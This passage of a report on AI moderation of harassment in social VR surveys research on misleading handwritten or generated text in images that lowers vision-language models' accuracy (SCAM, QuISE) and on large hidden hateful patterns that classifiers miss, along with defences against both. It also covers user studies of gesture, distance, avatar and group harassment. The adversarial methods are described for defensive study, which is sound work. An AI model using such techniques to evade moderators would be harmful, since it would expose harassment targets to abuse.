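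In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects next to handwritten notes that named something else, such as a clock with a note that read "taxi". They asked models which of the two the picture showed. Across 99 models that match pictures with captions, the notes reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The study also tested a smaller group of more capable models, including the version of GPT-4o that HarassGuard uses. Its accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, to 96.8%.

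This is reassuring, but telling a slap from a greeting is harder than telling a clock from a taxi, and a model probably relies more on text when the picture is unclear. More carefully chosen text also causes more errors. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on several kinds of misleading text. It correctly answered 99% of the questions about the photographs with notes, but only 55% when a vision-language model had written misleading text to suit each image.

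QuISE is also a defence against such text. It finds the words in an image that might affect the answer, then makes two copies of the image, each with different, irrelevant words in their place. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original image. Across four models, this corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that the text had caused and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong. A simpler defence, which asks the model to look out for suspicious text first, corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors.

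QuISE has a drawback: one model kept only about 80% of its performance on ordinary questions that require reading a sign or label. A moderator that judges only physical harassment rarely has to read anything, so it would lose little performance. One that also checks for abusive signs would have to examine the original image separately, because the edited copies might no longer contain the abuse. QuISE also works on single images, so it would have to edit six frames twice for every clip, slowing down a moderator that already takes 5.5 seconds.

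### Patterns that people notice and models miss

An image can also contain a hateful word or symbol as a large pattern within an innocent scene. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, collected 1,571 computer-generated images of this kind. Three annotators noticed the message at once in 1,031 of them, and in the other 540 only after the researchers blurred or shrunk the image. Six moderation classifiers each identified at most 24.5% of the images as hateful, and nine vision-language models each identified at most 10.2%.

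Qu and colleagues attribute this to the part of the model that converts an image into data, which captures mainly fine detail and misses the overall shape. Blurring an image and then raising its contrast made the messages much easier for models to detect.

*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) develops this idea into a more complete defence. The software makes several altered views of an image, selects the most useful ones and compares them with a set of known messages. It then classifies the message it finds as harmful or harmless. It averaged 93.2% accuracy across hateful and harmless images that it had not trained on. Because it relies on known messages, someone would presumably have to add each new symbol before the software could recognise it.

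Patterns of this kind would be more useful for displaying hateful symbols on an avatar or a wall than for hiding a slap, and HarassGuard isn't designed to detect such displays. A platform that checks avatars when users upload them could use slower methods than a live moderator can. It could also take pictures of the avatar from farther away, which may reveal a large pattern much as shrinking the image does.

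## What social VR users report: harassment through bodies, objects and groups

Researchers trained the video and motion detectors on acts they had chosen in advance, mostly punches, slaps and grabs. Social VR users describe a much wider range of harassment, and some of it would look harmless in a recording. Gerritse, Folpmers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Classifying Harms in Social VR* and found no agreed terminology for it. They added three categories, based on gesture, space and the platform's own systems, to the usual verbal, physical and environmental harms.

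### Who the researchers asked

Schulenberg and colleagues interviewed 39 social VR users in March and April 2022, recruiting them through Reddit, Facebook and Twitter. The interviews averaged 102 minutes. Thirty-two participants lived in the United States, and nearly half were Black. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and the interviewers explained AI using Siri and computer-controlled game opponents as examples, so many participants probably imagined something more rigid than a language model.

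Two studies from October 2026 focus on disabled users. In *Beyond Harassment*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 67 disabled people in the US, recruited through non-profit organisations. All of them had told others in social VR about their disability and had experienced harassment there, so the survey can show what forms harassment takes but not how common it is. Participants described 152 incidents, which the table sorts by kind. The last column is an inference from the descriptions, not a survey result.

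| Kind of harassment | Incidents | What a transcript would probably contain |
|---|---|---|
| Insults and mockery about a disability | 43 | Usually the abuse itself |
| Social exclusion | 28 | Little or nothing |
| Physical harassment | 16 | Perhaps a protest from the target |
| Invasive personal questions | 14 | The question, but not whether it was welcome |
| Treating disability as inability | 13 | Contempt, often without a slur |
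| Mimicking a disability | 12 | Perhaps a joke |
| Sexual harassment | 11 | Only what people said aloud |
| Accusations of faking a disability | 11 | The accusation |
| Triggering symptoms on purpose | 3 | At best, the target's earlier explanation |
| Overhearing abuse of others | 1 | Abuse with no clear target |

Li and colleagues count 81 of the incidents as verbal, so a good voice moderator might catch many of them. To catch most of the other 71, a moderator would need evidence of what people did.

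For *Safety vs. Social Image*, researchers spent about two hours with each of 11 disabled people. Participants wore a headset and watched a fictional harasser insult them, gesture at them or change into a mocking avatar at four distances, then helped design protections. The group is small and the scenes were deliberately mild, but this is the only one of these studies in which everyone responded to the same events.

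Weerasinghe, Macdonald and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Mute and Block*, surveyed which safety tools social VR users adopt and how effective they are. Most of this research has the same cultural bias. *Avatar Appearance and Behavior of Potential Harassers Affect Users' Perceptions* (2024) points out that earlier studies drew mainly on Western users, and a gesture that is rude in one country may mean nothing in another.

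### Gestures and mimicry

One man in the survey told someone in social VR that he feared germs and was extremely afraid of people who pick their noses. The other person picked their nose and laughed. When he said he was serious, they told him he would never be able to go outside, because everyone does it. He kept thinking about this afterwards and found it harder to go shopping.

Nose-picking is at worst bad manners, but it became harassment here because the person doing it had just learned that it would frighten him. To recognize this, a detector would need his explanation, the gesture and the laugh, in that order. HarassGuard classifies each ten-second clip separately and receives no sound, so it would have none of this context.

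Mimicry is also hard to judge from movement alone. Another man described people stumbling and making jokes at the expense of disabled people. The same stumble could come from a badly calibrated headset or from someone who walks that way. To identify an imitation, a detector would have to check how the person moved a few minutes earlier and whether someone nearby really moves like that. A simpler rule against odd movement would penalize some of the disabled users it was meant to protect.

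Interpreting a gesture also requires knowing whom it is aimed at. When the fictional harasser in *Safety vs. Social Image* stood far away, eight of the 11 participants couldn't tell whom he was harassing. One thought a thumbs-down might be for someone behind him.

### Distance and touch

Participants in that study rated how safe they felt, on a five-point scale, for each of four distance zones defined by the anthropologist Edward Hall. The intimate zone extends to 1.5 feet (about half a metre) from a person, the personal zone to 4 feet (1.2 metres), the social zone to 12 feet and the public zone to 25 feet and beyond.

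Distance affected the ratings much more than the kind of harassment. Partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with the variation left unexplained, was 0.41 for distance and 0.07 for the kind of harassment. The researchers had marked the nearest zone in red and the farthest in green, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced participants. But participants also explained that as the harasser came closer, they became surer that he was targeting them and meant harm. Nine of the 11 said the personal zone was the point where they would no longer tolerate the harassment.

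Six participants disliked having a stranger very close to them, regardless of what the stranger did. Avatars can pass through each other, so a stranger does not have to stop at the edge of someone's body the way people do in a physical room.

One of the 11 had experienced stalking in social VR. A stalker may never touch anyone or speak. Unlike someone who happens to be walking the same way, a stalker closes the gap again each time the other person moves away. A platform already stores both positions, so software could count how often this happens over several minutes. It would still have to distinguish stalking from guided tours, games of tag and crowds around a stage.

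### What an avatar looks like

One person Schulenberg and colleagues interviewed described an extremely loud troll who uses a gigantic avatar to block everyone's view. The interviewee thought an AI could spot this easily, and he is probably right, since avatar size and loudness are simple to measure.

Mockery is harder to detect. One woman in the survey by Li and colleagues had an avatar that showed her disability. Other users mimicked her by adding the same signs of disability to their own avatars, and she stopped using hers for a while. Each copied avatar might have been acceptable on its own, so a detector would have to compare the avatars and determine who had copied whom.

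Banning disability signs such as wheelchairs from avatars would be worse, because disabled people also use them. A wheelchair user in *Safety vs. Social Image* reported that people had mistaken their avatar for a troll's because wheelchairs are so rare in virtual worlds.

Even the targets sometimes missed the mockery. Five of the 11 participants had to approach the mocking avatar to see its details, and some didn't recognise the internet joke it was based on. This may explain why they felt safer with the avatar than with verbal abuse. Once they understood the mockery, several considered the avatar more malicious than a rude gesture because the harasser had taken the trouble to find or make it.

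### Objects, pictures, lights and sounds

Other users can interfere with an avatar's cane or wheelchair. *Safety vs. Social Image* cites an earlier diary study in which people pushed disabled users' virtual wheelchairs without permission. All four participants with a virtual cane felt that a harasser in the personal zone could snatch it, and two feared that he would throw it at them. A detector would need information about whose cane it is and whether its owner offered it, because the movement of taking it could be identical either way.

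Whether a picture is harassment depends on its setting. Holding up a sexual drawing in front of a stranger is harassment, but one of Schulenberg's participants asked whether an AI would also flag the nudes in a virtual art museum. The moderator would have to account for who displayed the picture, where, and whether people had chosen to look at it.

Users can also harass others with flashing light. A woman with a neurological disorder told Li and colleagues that intense flashes made her feel a seizure coming on before she could block the person responsible. HarassGuard's frames are widely spaced, so it might record a bright room and then a dark one, or miss the flashing altogether.

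Sound causes harm in ways that a list of forbidden words can't cover. *How virtual 3D spaces can intensify harm and what must change*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that headset speakers sit very close to the ears and that abusers exploit this. Many virtual worlds also make a voice louder as its owner approaches, so the volume at the abuser's microphone is a poor guide to what the target hears. Laughter can be part of the abuse too. One woman with low vision described someone repeatedly remarking that she couldn't see things because of her eyes, while the others laughed and agreed. A transcript might include the remarks but leave out the laughter.

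### Several people at once

Social exclusion was the second most common kind of incident in the survey. An autistic woman joined some people who looked at her and then went on talking as if she weren't there. She stayed for a while, hoping they would include her. Software could perhaps detect that nobody answered her, but it couldn't tell whether the others felt contempt, were shy or were absorbed in their conversation. No sensible rule would require strangers to talk to one another, so much exclusion will remain outside moderation however well the software works.

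Groups can also surround someone. One of the 25 VR users interviewed for *Harassment in Social VR* (2019) described a group crowding in. Five people can trap someone in the middle even if each of them stands at a permitted distance. To detect this, a moderator has to analyse the group's formation and how the person inside it tries to move.

Bystanders can take part in harassment just by agreeing with it. One survey participant heard someone say that disabled people should not be allowed to have children, and the bystanders sided with the speaker. Processing each microphone separately helps with transcription, but a moderator that does this would classify a bystander's "yes, exactly" as harmless. It would have to merge the transcripts in the order people spoke to identify what the bystander was agreeing with.

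A group can even harass someone with the platform's safety tools. *Safety vs. Social Image* cites earlier research that found users had used removal votes against members of marginalised groups. In the record, such a vote looks like a community removing a troublemaker.

### Friendly words from a hostile body

eSafety observes that abuse in virtual worlds often combines gesture, movement, distance, text, images and voice. In combination, one of these can reverse the meaning of another. The wheelchair user whom people had mistaken for a troll said they would greet someone in a wheelchair avatar with a compliment about having "a chair like me". That would be friendly coming from them, but mockery coming from a man who had just changed his avatar to copy theirs.

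A moderator that judges each channel alone can miss evidence that accumulates across channels. As an invented example, suppose one encounter in 1,000 is abusive, and that a close approach is three times as common in abusive encounters as in harmless ones, a sudden change of avatar five times as common, and laughter twice as common. Each sign alone raises the chance of abuse to 0.5% or less, so the moderator passes every channel. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds of abuse by 30 (3 × 5 × 2), which raises the chance to about 3%.

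That is enough to justify a closer look but far too little to justify a ban. Even 3% is probably too high, because the signs aren't independent. Friends who are fooling around also come close, change avatars and laugh, often at the same time.

The connections between events are better evidence, including whether the man changed his avatar after seeing the wheelchair, whether the two had met before, and whether the other person laughed too or backed away. A generative moderator could in principle use all this if the developer gave it one timeline of speech, movement and avatar changes. The published prototypes receive much less, with only sound for Safe Guard and only pictures for HarassGuard. Requiring separate detectors to agree, as Safe Guard does, would make this case even harder to catch, since the words would never trigger a flag.

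### Friendship, play and permission

Users repeatedly told researchers that the same act can be fine in one setting and abusive in another. One of Schulenberg's participants worried that an AI would block two friends for calling each other rude names they both enjoy. Another mentioned horror worlds, where players are supposed to frighten and disrupt one another.

Li and colleagues suggest that platforms detect words such as "crippled" in speech and chat. But two participants in *Safety vs. Social Image* described disabled friends who use "cripple" as a joke among themselves. A moderator that relied on a word list would punish these friends, but harassers could easily fool one that accepted every claim of friendship.

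The platform's friends list helps somewhat in judging whether behavior is welcome, but people don't consent to everything their friends do. People who know each other may also be better at hurting each other. One woman in the survey said that sarcastic remarks from coworkers had gradually made her think less of herself.

Targets also react differently. Some participants in *Safety vs. Social Image* assumed the harasser was ignorant or making a clumsy joke, and six wanted to give him time to correct his behaviour. Yet one of those six also felt that a single mocking avatar made everyone in the room unsafe, so no label on a training clip can represent both reactions.

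A more workable rule would be to look for people who continue after someone says no, moves away or puts up a barrier, because both the refusal and the continuation are observable. The rule has a serious gap, because it misses harassment of people who freeze, so silence can't count as consent. In the survey, 31 people described intrusive thoughts about the harassment, and some of them had felt stuck or unable to respond while it was happening.

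### Harassment that nobody planned for

Nothing in the incidents that Li and colleagues describe suggests that the harassers were trying to fool a moderator. The person who picked their nose chose the gesture to upset one particular man. An AI moderator would probably have missed it, but that would have been an ordinary error rather than the result of evasion.

A platform can prepare for evasion by having testers attack its moderator and by updating it when a new trick spreads. To address harassment that nobody anticipated, it has to learn from targets what is happening to them. Before their survey, Li and colleagues derived eight kinds of harassment from a review of 32 papers. Only four of the 152 incidents fell outside these. In three, someone triggered symptoms on purpose, and in the fourth, the participant overheard abuse of others. The true share of such incidents may be larger, because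 participants chose from the list of eight before describing their experiences, which may have steered what they remembered.

A platform that uses a generative moderator could add a sentence to the prompt forbidding users to provoke a symptom that someone has disclosed. But to apply that rule, the moderator would need a record of who had disclosed which symptoms, so the platform would be storing information about users' health.

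One participant in *Safety vs. Social Image* proposed that the system ask for permission only after someone has tried to touch a cane three times, so that it wouldn't react to accidental bumps. A harasser who learned the number could deliberately grab each person's cane twice without triggering the request.

### What users hope for

Most of the people Schulenberg and colleagues interviewed welcomed the idea of an AI moderator. They expected it to apply the same standard every time, watch many rooms at once and never need a break. One compared it to shop cameras, which deter thieves who think they could get past the staff. Many also thought it would be fairer than a person. One woman imagined a human moderator judging a Black user more harshly than a white user for the same conduct.

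Some of these hopes fit the rule-following program participants had in mind better than they fit a language model, which can change its decision when someone respells a word or disputes the decision. A language model may well still deter casual harassers, as long as they don't discover how much harassment it misses.

Participants also had doubts about AI moderation. One pointed out that an AI has whatever biases its makers give it. Another, who had heard that some developers believe nobody can be harassed in VR, wanted the moderation team to consist mainly of people who have experienced harassment. A third feared that an AI would simply punish people, while a human moderator might give them a second chance.

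Users disagreed about privacy. Some trusted a machine more than a human moderator, who might repeat things overheard at a work meeting. But a volunteer moderator on VRChat predicted that the platform would die if it announced that AI was recording people's voices. He would accept AI moderation if the company published the code. Publishing it might earn trust, but it would also let harassers practise evading the moderator on their own copy.

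### Protection that needs no detection

A platform can prevent some harassment without judging whether an act is harassment. A personal boundary depends only on coordinates, so users cannot get an exception by choosing different words or gestures. It can also protect people from acts that no rule mentions.

The personal boundary in Horizon Worlds keeps other avatars about a metre away, but most participants in *Safety vs. Social Image* found a harasser intolerable within 1.2 metres. A wider boundary would make ordinary conversation awkward, and no boundary stops someone giving a thumbs-down from across the room. The boundary also keeps out people whose company is welcome. Some disabled users, for example, like others to take an interest in their virtual cane or wheelchair, provided they ask first.

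One consent setting addresses that problem with a shield that appears when someone reaches for the avatar's cane and tells that person to ask first. When researchers showed it to participants, one objected that it might react to people who were only wandering past. Several preferred to set different rules for different people, such as skipping the request for someone with a good record.

Participants also preferred rules that came from the platform and applied to everyone in the room. They feared retaliation if a harasser could see that they had activated a protection, and some didn't want to look oversensitive. eSafety likewise favours default protections over moderation after the event. A limit on how fast lights can flash would be a good default, since it would protect people who have never mentioned a seizure disorder.

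One proposal in *Safety vs. Social Image* seems riskier. When the system suspects hostility, it would enclose the two people in a private bubble where no one else can see or hear them, so that they can settle the matter. This would spare the target embarrassment but leave them alone with the harasser, without witnesses.

Targets can judge for themselves what is abusive and block or report the person responsible. This works for a gesture that no detector recognises, but it leaves the work to the person who was just abused. *Harassment in Social Virtual Reality* (Blackwell, 2019) describes the time and emotional effort that documenting abuse takes. Participants in *Enabling Developers, Protecting Users* said that it can be hard to find the right person to block in a crowd.

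One of Schulenberg's participants suggested counting each block as a report. The AI would ignore the first, perhaps remove someone after 20, and pass any appeal to a person. But people block each other for many reasons. Chen (2025) analysed Reddit discussions about four social VR platforms and found users who had blocked others because they disliked an avatar or had quarrelled with a friend. The number of blocks also depends on how many people someone meets. Twenty blocks from 40 people are alarming, but a popular performer could easily collect 20 from an audience of 10,000. Even a rate of blocks per encounter would be vulnerable to coordinated false reports from a harasser's friends.

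Software can help the target decide what to do without deciding for them. Participants in *Safety vs. Social Image* wanted a prompt when a stranger came very close or a conversation turned hostile, offering to block the person or record what was happening. Users can dismiss a mistaken prompt, so a platform can show one on much weaker evidence than a ban would require.
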